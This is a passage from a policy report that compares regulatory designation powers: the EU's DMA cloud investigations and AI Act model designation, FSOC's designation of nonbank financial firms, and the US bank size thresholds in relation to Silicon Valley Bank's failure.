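A firm might reasonably ask what purpose a published threshold serves if the Commission can designate firms that fall below it. AWS and Microsoft have mostly made other complaints in public. ICLE makes this one most clearly, arguing that if the Commission picks AWS and Azure because they are bigger than their competitors, it is replacing the DMA's thresholds with an "undisclosed set of lower ones". ICLE's main example is Google Cloud. The Commission has not publicly explained why Microsoft's 21% of the world market calls for an investigation and Google's 14% does not.

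The European Commission has not answered this directly. In its June announcement, it said only that a large platform that misses the thresholds may still meet the three requirements. The thresholds are therefore a shortcut for showing that a firm meets the requirements.

Designating these services below the user thresholds is hard to fault legally. The DMA included Article 3(8) from the start, so no firm could safely assume that a low user count protected it, and the list of covered services included cloud computing. In 1963, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise did not treat bank mergers below its 30% figure as automatically safe.

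The complaint about Google is harder to dismiss because the Commission chooses whom to investigate under Article 3(8), and EU law requires it to treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason not to. In the ByteDance case, the General Court rejected an argument based on how the Commission had treated another company, but it did so because designation is mandatory once a firm meets the thresholds and fails to rebut the presumptions. ICLE expects a challenge over the unequal treatment. The Commission could reduce the risk of a challenge, and make the power more predictable for other firms, by explaining in its decision why it left Google out.

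From 12 January 2027, the Data Act will ban the fees that cloud providers charge customers for switching, removing one of the obstacles that worry the Commission. The Commission's report on whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services is due around May 2027. ICLE calls this sequence backward because the Commission would designate the companies before knowing whether the resulting duties would help. Supporters of designation see more urgency. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* accuses both companies of locking in customers and shutting out competitors.

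### What a similar AI case would take

When the Commission opened the cloud investigations, competition authorities in Britain, France and the Netherlands had already studied the industry, and the Dutch authority also contributed to the investigations. The Commission still needed seven months to reach a preliminary view. The AI Office would usually have much less existing research to draw on, since a model that deserves designation might have been on the market for only a few weeks.

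A twelve-month investigation would also be much less useful for a model than for a cloud service. AWS has led its market for years, but the leading AI models change every few months, so evidence that a model was near the frontier in January might no longer support a designation in December. Under the Marketplace ruling, the General Court judges a designation on the facts when the Commission adopts it, so the AI Office would have to update its comparison shortly before the decision.

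Designating an AI model would be easier in some ways. The AI Office could test the model directly, which is quicker than surveying customers about the cost of leaving a supplier. It would not have to prove that the model was a gateway or that its position would last, and the AI Act prescribes no separate market investigation. The extra duties would apply as soon as the decision was made, with no six-month preparation period. A few months therefore seems more realistic than a year, provided that the AI Office has enough staff and the provider cooperates.

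The work needed to designate the model would depend on why it was below the threshold. A language model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations that matched the leaders on most tests would resemble iPadOS, where the user count supported designation and the Commission only had to make up for a small shortfall. A specialized model like ESM3 is closer to the cloud services, because the threshold measures something only weakly related to the reason for concern. The Commission would then need to explain what it was measuring instead and apply the same measure to similar models. Testing several such models together would take more effort at first, but it would give the Commission a reason for not designating some of them, which it has yet to offer for Google Cloud.

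## The Financial Stability Oversight Council and the designation of nonbank firms

In the cloud investigations, the Commission has to prove its case because Amazon's and Microsoft's services never reached the DMA's user thresholds. US financial regulators have to prove theirs for every nonbank firm they want to designate, however large. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or the Council) place a nonbank financial firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but the law sets no numerical threshold above which a firm is presumed to belong there.

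Congress wrote the section after a financial crisis in which much of the trouble came from firms that were not banks. The insurer AIG alone received government commitments of up to $182 billion. The Act used fixed size thresholds for large banks and relied on designation for other financial firms. People in the industry call a designated firm a nonbank SIFI (systemically important financial institution). The Council has designated four firms, most recently in December 2014, and none is still designated.

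### What section 113 requires

The Council can designate a firm on either of two grounds, which it restates in a proposal in the Federal Register (2026). On the distress ground, it must find that "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten the financial stability of the United States. On the activities ground, it must find that the firm's size, interconnections or mix of business could pose such a threat, even while the firm is healthy. The Council used the distress ground for all four firms. Read literally, that ground requires the Council to consider how much harm the firm's collapse could do, but not how likely a collapse is. Much of the later dispute has been about whether the Council should also consider that likelihood.

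The Act lists ten considerations for the Council to weigh:

- the firm's leverage, meaning how far it relies on borrowed money
- its off-balance-sheet exposures
- its dealings with other large financial firms
- its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and governments
- its importance to low-income and underserved communities
- whether it owns its assets or manages them for others
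- the scale, concentration and mix of its activities
- how closely other regulators already supervise it
- its financial assets
- its liabilities, including any reliance on short-term funding

The Council can add any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. As with Annex XIII of the AI Act, the list has no weights.

The Council can designate only a firm that is "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, meaning that those activities account for at least 85% of its revenue or assets. This threshold is legally binding, but it determines which firms are eligible, not how risky they are. The Council could therefore designate General Electric's finance arm but not General Electric itself. The Federal Reserve did not adopt its rule on how to apply the test until April 2013. Business groups had warned that the Council might face lawsuits if it designated any firm before then, according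 to Insurance Journal (2013), although the Council did not consider the rule essential.

#### The vote

The Council's ten voting members are the heads of nine federal financial agencies and an insurance expert appointed by the President. At least two-thirds of the members then serving must vote for a designation, which means seven if every seat is filled. One of those votes must come from the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council and whom the President can dismiss at any time. A President who dislikes designations can therefore stop them without changing the law or persuading any other regulator.

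The Council votes twice. After the first vote, it sends the firm a written explanation of the proposed designation, and the firm has 30 days to request a nonpublic hearing. The second vote makes the designation final. In an emergency, the Council can designate a firm before giving notice or holding a hearing, but it needs the same majority.

#### Going to court, and getting out

A designated firm has 30 days to sue in a federal district court, which can overturn the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, the judge reviews whether the Council considered the relevant evidence, followed its own published policies and gave adequate reasons, but does not decide whether the firm is dangerous.

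The Council must review every designation at least once a year. This is more generous to firms than the AI Act, under which a provider has to ask for reassessment and give new reasons. But releasing a firm takes the same two-thirds vote as designating it, including the Treasury Secretary's, so the Secretary can block either decision.

Designation immediately puts a firm under Federal Reserve supervision. The detailed standards for capital, liquidity and risk management come later, because the Federal Reserve has to tailor them to the firm. The Council and the firm therefore argue about a designation before either knows what it will require. The Federal Reserve did not propose standards for the designated insurers until June 2016, almost three years after the first designations. It had not finished them when the last insurer's designation ended in 2018, so many of the safeguards that designation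 was meant to trigger never took effect for the insurers.

### The 2012 screen and why it was not a presumption

The Council's first guidance, attached to a rule of 11 April 2012, divided the designation process into three stages. Stage 1 was a numerical screen. In Stage 2, the Council studied the firms the screen had identified, using public information and data that regulators already held. In Stage 3, it collected information from the firm itself and decided whether to propose a designation.

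A US firm passed the Stage 1 screen if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and met at least one of five other measures:

- $30 billion in credit default swaps written on the firm's debt (contracts that pay out if the firm defaults)
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities, meaning what it owed on contracts tied to the price of something else
- $20 billion in outstanding debt
- a leverage ratio of 15 to 1, comparing total assets with equity
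- short-term debt, due within a year, equal to 10% of total assets

An insurer with $60 billion in assets and $3.75 billion in equity would have a leverage ratio of 16 to 1, so the screen would catch it even if it had little debt and few derivatives. The debt measure easily caught large firms. A firm with $200 billion in assets would meet it by borrowing only a tenth of that amount. Officials expected the screen to catch fewer than 50 firms.

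The insurer in this example would not have had to file anything, take on new duties or rebut a presumption that it was dangerous. If a firm met the screen's criteria, the Council only took a closer look, and it did not designate the firm if the evidence was inconclusive. The Council could still review, on other grounds, any nonbank firm that did not meet the criteria. It acknowledged that its measures might be poorly suited to some industries, such as asset management, in which firms mostly invest other people's money and have modest balance sheets of their own.

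#### What a presumption would have changed

If Congress had attached a presumption to the same thresholds, as the EU later did with its own thresholds in the DMA and the AI Act, every firm above them would have been a nonbank SIFI unless it rebutted the presumption. The Council would have had dozens of rebuttals to judge at once. Some firms would probably have been designated by mistake, at least for a while, including firms whose only unusual feature was high leverage.

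The screen avoided those mistakes because no firm could be designated on its numbers alone. It was also slow. The Council took 21 months after the Act passed to settle its guidance, and another 15 to designate a firm. In April 2013, nearly three years after the Act, Insurance Journal could report only that three firms were thought to be in the final stages of review.

The larger difference is that if the regulator does nothing, the safeguards apply under the AI Act but not under section 113. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the extra duties unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal, whereas a nonbank firm comes under the section 113 safeguards only if the Council designates it. The Council did not have to designate a firm that met the screening thresholds, or explain publicly why it had not. Its usual policy is not to name firms under review, so outsiders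 could not tell whether the Council had studied and cleared a firm or had never looked at it closely.

The Council dropped the numerical thresholds from Stage 1 when it rewrote its guidance in 2019 and has not restored them, so a nonbank firm now has no published figure to measure itself against.

### Four designations and how they ended

| Firm | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
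| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after it had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it had sold most of its business |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, after a new analysis of the risks |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court judgment |

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is the best example of designation changing a firm's behavior. It had depended heavily on short-term borrowing from investors, which became scarce in 2008. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and seek release from designation. It applied in March 2016, and the Council released it three months later. By then GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, moved away from short-term funding, given up its US banks and stopped lending to American consumers.

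The sale is roughly what a supporter of designation would hope for, since the firm removed the danger to escape supervision. But General Electric had other reasons to sell. Investors had never valued the finance business highly, and after 2008 many saw it as a liability. Designation probably strengthened an existing case for selling. A conglomerate can also sell its finance arm and remain in business, whereas a life insurer that wanted to shrink by half would have to give up core business.

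AIG had already done much of its shrinking when the Council designated it, and it did not contest the designation. By the time the Council released it, AIG was about half its pre-crisis size and had wound down most of the derivatives business that had nearly destroyed it. The Council voted six to three for release. Janet Yellen, whom President Obama had chosen to lead the Federal Reserve, voted for release under a Treasury Secretary appointed by President Trump, so the split was not simply along party lines.

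Prudential's release is harder to attribute to changes at the company, which had more assets in 2018 than in 2013. The main change was in the Council's analysis of how quickly policyholders would withdraw money in a crisis and how much damage the resulting sale of assets would do. State supervision of the group had also become stronger. The new analysis may well have been better, but it led a later Council to reverse the finding that the firm was a threat to the country's financial stability. A published numerical threshold would make such reversals less likely.

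### The MetLife judgment

MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, was the only designated firm to sue. On 30 March 2016, in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set aside its designation. She found that the Council's reasoning was flawed in three respects, but did not establish that MetLife was safe.

The Council departed from its own guidance when it designated MetLife. The 2012 guidance sorted the statutory considerations into six categories, and the Council had written that three of them (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny) would help it judge how vulnerable a firm was to distress. For MetLife, it assumed distress and assessed only the consequences. That may be a natural reading of the statute, which covers firms whose distress "could" pose a threat, but an agency that changes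 a policy has to acknowledge the change and give reasons, and the Council insisted that it had changed nothing.

Judge Collyer also found that the Council had not shown the harm it predicted. The Council's guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. The Council had added up what other firms stood to lose if MetLife failed, but it had not estimated their actual losses after collateral and other protections, or explained how those losses would destabilize the market.

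Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had held the previous year that the Environmental Protection Agency acted unreasonably by ignoring costs when deciding whether to regulate power plants. She also treated cost as relevant to risk, because an expensive designation could itself weaken MetLife.

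The Council appealed, but after the change of administration it joined MetLife in asking the appeals court to dismiss the case, which the court did in January 2018. No higher court has therefore ruled on any of the three points, and another district judge would be free to disagree, particularly about costs, which section 113 does not mention.

The contrast with ByteDance shows how much the burden of proof matters. The General Court upheld ByteDance's designation despite the Commission's errors because the company's own evidence was too weak. MetLife did not need to prove much about itself. Without a presumption, only the Council's reasoning supported the designation, so MetLife won by finding gaps in it. The burden does not explain the whole difference, because American and European courts also review decisions differently.

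The judgment also gave each later administration good reason to care which promises the guidance contains. The Council had written its 2012 guidance voluntarily, and MetLife used it to win. Promises to analyze costs or estimate likelihoods give a designated firm more to challenge in court.

### Three rewrites of the guidance

The Council has replaced its guidance twice since 2012 and proposed a third replacement in March 2026. The statute has remained the same throughout.

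| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Council starts | Firms that pass the screen | Risky activities | No fixed order | Risky activities |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No commitment | Yes | No commitment | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Vulnerability is a factor, but the Council did not assess it for MetLife | Yes | No commitment | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |
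| Chance to cure the risk first | No set step | Firm hears the concerns early and may act on them | Same as 2019 | Council also identifies remedies, generally for completion within 180 days |

The Council passed the 2019 version unanimously, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). In April 2023 it proposed to undo much of that version in *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2023), and it adopted the replacement that November. On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 version, the U.S. Treasury announced. The Council's members changed between these decisions, as did the President who appointed most of them.

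#### Activities before firms

Under an activities-based approach, the Council looks first for a risky practice across the financial system and asks existing regulators to deal with it. Suppose many investment funds promise customers their money back at a day's notice but hold loans that take weeks to sell. If all the customers asked for their money at once, the funds would have to sell the loans at whatever price they could get. Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would work out what might set off such a run, how losses would spread, how large they would be and whether they could seriously damage the economy. It would then encourage the funds' regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to change the rules for all of them. It would consider designating an individual fund company only if this did not or could not work.

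The approach makes sense for a danger like this one, because designating the largest fund company would leave its competitors doing the same thing under fewer rules, and customers might move to them. The Council makes this argument about competition in the Federal Register notice and adds that existing regulators usually know more about the firms and products concerned.

The Council cannot regulate an activity. Section 120 of the Act lets it recommend stricter rules to a regulator, but the regulator can decline. The 2026 proposal would let the Council send a regulator written notice of a risk and request a written response by a set date, but the regulator could still refuse to act. Where no regulator has authority over the activity, the Council can only suggest legislation to Congress. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), written with two other advocacy groups, argues that recommendations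 are useful but cannot replace designation, especially when the danger comes from one firm.

AIG before 2008 is the obvious example in support of that objection. It was dangerous because derivatives were unusually concentrated in one part of the company. A Council that looked at activities first might have spent a long time consulting the regulators of everyone who used derivatives while AIG kept selling them.

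#### Weighing costs against benefits

The proposal would allow a designation only if its expected benefits justified its expected costs. The Sullivan & Cromwell memo on the proposal notes that this is consistent with the MetLife judgment. The costs would include compliance, examinations and extra capital, as well as any loss of credit to the wider economy. The main benefit would be making a financial crisis less likely or less severe.

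The benefits of designation are harder to estimate than the costs. Suppose designation would cost a firm and its customers $200 million a year, and a crisis would cost the economy $5 trillion. Designation would pay for itself if it reduced the annual probability of a crisis by at least 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000. No available method could distinguish a reduction that small from zero, so a slight change in the effect an analyst assumed could determine whether designation appeared worthwhile.

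The Council acknowledges part of this problem. It would quantify only what it reasonably could, explain what it could not quantify, and weigh the rest by judgment. It also acknowledges that it cannot know the costs before designation, because the Federal Reserve writes the tailored standards afterwards. For a firm that mostly does bank-like business, it might therefore estimate the costs from those of the rules for banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets.

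Public Citizen objects that the requirement is contrary to the statute and would bias decisions against designation, because a firm's costs are much easier to add up than the benefits of preventing a crisis. The practical objection is strong. Considering costs is reasonable, but making designation depend on a comparison that nobody can perform reliably lets the firm's lawyers challenge every uncertain assumption. The statutory objection is less certain, since section 113 neither requires nor forbids the analysis and the only court to consider the question faulted the Council for ignoring costs.

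#### How likely is distress?

As part of the same analysis, the Council would estimate how likely the firm is to be in "imminent danger of insolvency or defaulting on its financial obligations." It would look at leverage, reliance on short-term funding and similar weaknesses, and assume that the economy and the financial industry were already under stress.

If two firms would cause equal damage by failing but one is far more fragile, supervising that one is worth more. Without estimating how likely a firm is to fail, the Council could designate a very large firm with hardly any debt just because its failure would be a catastrophe.

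Public Citizen objects that Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in 2008, appeared to be in good condition immediately before it failed. Designation is a precaution, so a test that a firm meets only when it already looks weak would come too late. The Council has partly met this objection. It would not have to find that distress was "reasonably likely", and would use its estimate of that likelihood only to judge the benefits of designation. But a low estimate would still reduce the calculated benefits, so the designation could fail the cost-benefit test.

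#### Economic growth as a stability risk

Unlike the 2019 guidance, the 2026 proposal would treat impediments to economic growth, including rules that place "undue burdens" on finance, as a possible source of financial instability. It would also count slower growth among the costs of a designation. The Council could therefore consider growth twice, first when it decides which risks matter and again when it decides whether designation is worthwhile. The Council would also stop listing "destabilizing activities" among the vulnerabilities it considers, because it found the category circular and poorly defined. Public Citizen regrets the change because the category let the Council look at firms that create risky products and sell them on to others.

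#### A chance to fix the problem first

The proposal would add a cure step, although firms could already act on the Council's concerns during a review. After its preliminary study, the Council would identify what the firm or its regulators could do to remove the threat, and it would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. If they succeeded, it could drop the case.

This would let a firm avoid designation by making the kind of changes GE Capital made to have its designation removed. It would also solve a problem of unclear criteria, since a firm with no published threshold to stay below would at least learn what it had to change. This seems the easiest part of the proposal to defend. A law on AI models could use a similar step where the danger depends on something the developer can change, such as who has access to the model.

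Designation can take about two years. If the Council told a firm on 1 March 2027 that it was under review, the Council would have to give at least 60 days' notice before voting on whether to begin an in-depth evaluation, so the vote could come at the end of April. If the Council instead identified remedies then and allowed the full 180 days, the in-depth evaluation might not start until late October. That evaluation has no deadline. MetLife's took about 17 months from the notice that it had reached the final stage to its designation. On that schedule, the Council might designate the firm in early 2029, possibly under a different President and with different members. The firm could also have a hearing and sue.

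The Council itself lists delay as the proposal's main drawback, since designating a firm sooner might be a better way to handle some threats. It would keep its power to designate firms in an emergency, but a firm that needed an emergency designation would probably need rescuing as well. Higher capital requirements take time to meet and do little for a firm that is already failing.

### Where the proposal stands

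The public had until 14 May 2026 to comment (Debevoise, *Back to the Future*, 2026). On 15 July, Treasury staff briefed the Council on the comments, and the Council planned to keep working toward a final version of the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the Council's next reported meeting, on 29 September, covers fraud, bank supervision and the Council's budget but does not mention the guidance. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

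The 2023 guidance is therefore still in force. It makes designation easier than it was in 2020 or would be under the proposal, but this makes little difference in practice because the members who would have to vote for a designation have already voted to make designations harder. The proposed guidance would not bind them completely even once it was final. The Council describes it as nonbinding and could depart from it in a particular case if it acknowledged the change and gave reasons, which it failed to do with MetLife.

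#### The inspectors general

The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO), a group of watchdogs from the agencies that make up FSOC, set out to assess whether the 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats to financial stability. Its report, *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026), reaches no conclusion on that question because the proposed revisions would change the process so much.

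The auditors found that FSOC's committee for nonbank designations never met between December 2019 and July 2024, the period the audit covered, although its charter requires it to meet every quarter. FSOC explained that it had not identified or selected any company for designation, so the committee had nothing to do. Other committees that monitored risks met regularly during this period.

CIGFO accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter to require committee meetings only when a company is under in-depth review. The member agencies had told the auditors in a questionnaire that FSOC could do its job without the meetings. Their answer is reassuring about procedure, but it is rather weak evidence that the designation power was working, since the agencies were assessing an arrangement they run themselves. They may well be right that FSOC was able to designate a firm, but the audit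 does not show whether it would have been willing to.

### Restraint, or a power switched off?

The Council has made no designation since December 2014, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted when the proposal came out. People disagree about whether the lack of designations is good.

The financial industry mostly thinks the Council has been right to use designation sparingly. The Investment Adviser Association (IAA) and other trade groups regard designation as "a tool of last resort", and they criticized the 2023 guidance for making it easier and dropping the promise of a cost-benefit analysis. On this view, the Council spared firms a costly layer of supervision they did not need, while ordinary regulators dealt with the risks. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, who has a vote on the Council, went further in remarks reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's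 *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025). He called nonbank designation "misguided from the start" and warned that an activist Council could use it to punish companies that resist its agenda.

Some evidence supports restraint in designating firms. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve had to support money market funds and other parts of the nonbank system as investors rushed for cash. The strain came from many funds acting alike, and designating one or two of them would probably not have prevented it. When the Council worried about nonbank mortgage companies in 2024, under President Biden, it recommended action by regulators and Congress instead of designating any of them. Even the people most sympathetic to designation evidently saw some sense in trying other tools.

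Critics respond that the danger has grown while the Council has left its designation power unused. Public Citizen and its partners note that nonbank lenders now make two-thirds of all mortgages. They want the Council to evaluate large property insurers and mortgage lenders for designation, and they argue that firms will take greater risks if they no longer fear it. The last point is plausible, since an unused power restrains firms only while they think the Council might use it. Atkins's remarks and the balance of votes on the Council give them little reason to think so at present.

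Politics clearly affects whether the Council uses its designation power, but party control alone does not explain the record. The Council made all four designations under President Obama, and it also released GE Capital while he was in office. Under President Biden it removed several obstacles to designation but designated no firms. Timing may be part of the reason, because the Council finished its new guidance in November 2023, about 14 months before the next administration took office, and the final stage of MetLife's review alone had taken 17 months. A Council that needs several years to rewrite its guidance and then designate a firm can easily run out of time before the next election.

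The audit helps to separate the two readings because it found that the Council's designations committee had no cases to consider in almost five years. If restraint meant examining the most worrying firms and deciding each time that designation was unnecessary, the committee should have had some cases. The Council did monitor the financial system, and it may have been right that no firm needed the extra supervision. But it did not make that judgment firm by firm, at least not through the process it had created for the purpose.

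Outsiders would struggle to tell from the Council's use of Section 113 whether it was being careful or had lost interest. A presumption in favor of designating firms above a set size would have made the Council reveal at least some of its reasoning, because those firms would have needed a decision to avoid designation. Congress could gain part of this benefit without shifting the burden of proof to firms by requiring the Council to review every firm above a published size and explain each year why it had not designated them. The explanation could omit confidential details. The Treasury Secretary could still block a designation but would have to give a reason on the record.

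## US bank size thresholds after 2018 and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act applied stricter rules to banks above a set size, without requiring a Council vote. Section 165 required the Federal Reserve to impose "enhanced prudential standards" on every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in total assets. The standards cover capital, liquidity, stress tests and plans for winding up the company if it fails. The Federal Reserve could make them lighter for simpler companies, but the $50 billion threshold was fixed.

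In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Most of the standards do not apply automatically to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but the Federal Reserve can choose to impose any of them.

### What the Federal Reserve has to find

The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) sets out the conditions for imposing a standard on a company in the band. The Federal Reserve must determine that the standard is appropriate, either to limit risks to the country's financial stability or to promote the company's "safety and soundness". It must also consider the company's capital structure, riskiness, complexity, financial activities and size. It can apply a standard to one company or write a rule for a class of companies.

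The Federal Reserve's test for banks is easier to meet than the Council's test for nonbank firms, because the Federal Reserve needs only to conclude that a standard would make a bank safer.

Congress kept two requirements mandatory. The Federal Reserve must run periodic stress tests on every company in the band, and any publicly traded bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets must have a risk committee.

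The Federal Reserve has described the band as giving it discretion "to rebut the statutory presumption". The presumption favors the bank and the regulator has to rebut it, which is the reverse of the AI Act. A bank with $200 billion in assets is subject to only the two compulsory requirements unless the Federal Reserve imposes others.

### The 2019 rules

In October 2019, the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that sorted large banks into four categories, with lighter standards for each step down. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) is one of the main standards that differ between categories. It requires a bank to be able to cover its expected net outflows over 30 days of stress with assets it can quickly turn into cash.

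| Category | US banks covered | Federal Reserve stress test | LCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The eight global systemically important banks | Every year | Full |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Every year | Full |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year | Full, or reduced by 15% |
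| IV | At least $100 billion in assets and none of the above | Every two years | None, or 70% of the full requirement if short-term wholesale funding reaches $50 billion |

Some commenters said that size alone could not justify any standards in the band, and some wanted the Federal Reserve to decide case by case. The Federal Reserve answered that the law lets it set standards for classes of banks, and that size is a reasonable guide to how much damage a bank's distress could do and how hard the bank is to manage. It noted that banks' total assets had a correlation of over 90% with their trading assets, which are a sign of complexity. It gave Category IV banks reduced standards because size is the only indicator of risk they show.

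In effect, the Federal Reserve turned the discretionary band into a second fixed threshold at $100 billion, with weaker safeguards. Banks could predict what would apply to them, and the regulator did not have to argue about each bank.

Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve Board member, objected to the rules both when they were proposed and when they were finalized. Brainard (2018), in *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations*, pointed out that Congress had left the Board free to keep any of the standards for banks in the band, and that two banks of this size had run short of cash in the 2008 crisis and needed emergency takeovers. Brainard (2019), in *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard*, calculated that the final rules cut the LCR requirement for banks in the band by $167 billion. The rules also stopped requiring these companies to file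 plans for their own failure.

### What Silicon Valley Bank escaped

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life sciences companies. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, SVB's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put its largely uninsured deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

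The company had about $212 billion in assets by then. Its average assets had passed $100 billion in June 2021, so it spent its last 21 months in Category IV. The Federal Reserve compared the requirements the company faced with those it would have faced without the 2018 Act and the rules that followed.

| Requirement | In March 2023 | Without the 2018 and 2019 changes |
|---|---|---|
| LCR | None yet | Full requirement, which SVB would have missed by about $14 billion in February 2023 |
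| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | SVB could leave them out of its capital | SVB would have had to count them, lowering its capital by $1.9 billion |
| Federal Reserve stress test | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
| Stress tests run by the company | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Every quarter | Every month |
| Parent company's plan for its own failure | None | Required from 2019, though the agencies often extended deadlines |

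The first two rows depend on a foreign exposure test, not on the old $50 billion threshold. Before 2019, the full LCR and the rule on unrealized losses applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets *or* at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB passed the foreign exposure figure in 2020. Other banks of its size had to meet only the 70% version of the LCR, which SVB would have met in every month of its last year. The $14 billion shortfall therefore appears only if the foreign exposure test applies. Regulators replaced that test in 2019, although Brainard thought the 2018 Act did not require them to weaken the LCR at all. According to the review, SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion if the old rules had stayed.

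Delays also helped SVB avoid stricter liquidity rules and supervision. Its short-term wholesale funding reached $50 billion in December 2022, which made it subject to the 70% LCR, but only from the fourth quarter of 2023. The Federal Reserve had also raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. When it began, the supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20.

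### What the April 2023 review concluded

The review gives four causes for the failure. SVB's directors and managers did not control its risks. Supervisors did not see how vulnerable the bank had become, and were slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The fourth cause concerns the thresholds. The Federal Reserve concluded that its response to the 2018 Act, together with a change in supervisory policy, had lowered standards, made the rules more complex and encouraged less assertive supervision.

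Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof before criticizing one, though no formal policy required this. Supervisors also avoided applying large-bank standards early because they did not want to appear to go against policymakers' directives. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. An agreement requiring SVB to address its weaknesses took more than seven months to prepare, and the bank failed before the Federal Reserve delivered the agreement.

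The review says only that the missing requirements, had they applied, "may have" led SVB to hold more capital and liquid assets. It adds that it is difficult to divide the blame among several causes from one failure.

### Would the old requirements have saved it?

A study published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee estimates that SVB would have needed a liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) of 200%, twice the full requirement, to survive the withdrawals. It also estimates that an LCR of 100% would have reduced the bank's risk of running out of cash by less than 1%.

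The Federal Reserve's figures support the same conclusion. In February 2023 SVB's LCR was about 83%, which left it $14 billion short of 100%. That implies expected net outflows of roughly $80 billion over 30 days, but depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The missing $14 billion would have covered about a third of the first day's withdrawals. The finance scholar Darrell Duffie also thinks the failures exposed weaknesses in liquidity rules, because depositors now leave large banks much faster than they used to, but he blames the failures themselves on insufficient capital.

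Stricter capital rules might not have been enough either. Counting the unrealized losses would have reduced SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, well above the 7% it needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the Federal Reserve's severe stress test scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates on government debt, so SVB could have passed the test while remaining exposed to the rise in rates that hurt it.

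These calculations are convincing about the run, but less so about the two years before it. If SVB had been required to publish its LCR every quarter, managers and investors might have noticed the problem in 2022, when the bank had time to raise capital or move into shorter-term investments. Company-run stress tests could have used scenarios suited to its business. But SVB tended to change its assumptions when it disliked a result, so more frequent tests might have produced little except further reassuring results.

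A second official review supports the skeptics' view of the thresholds. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, commissioned it from outside the institution. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as internal, with a short timetable and limited scope. Bowman announced the first results on 18 September (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). They blame a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

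The later review's independence is in dispute. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers objected that the consulting firm hired for the review had close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules, and that Bowman had voted for those rules. The 2023 review had a different weakness, because the Federal Reserve was examining its own supervision. Both reviews still concluded that supervisors were too slow to act.

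### Attempts to move the thresholds since 2023

The Federal Reserve could tighten the rules for banks in the band without a new law. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Biden administration called for tighter rules on large regional banks. In *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, the blog bankregblog expected regulators to go further and restore the full liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) for Category III banks as well.

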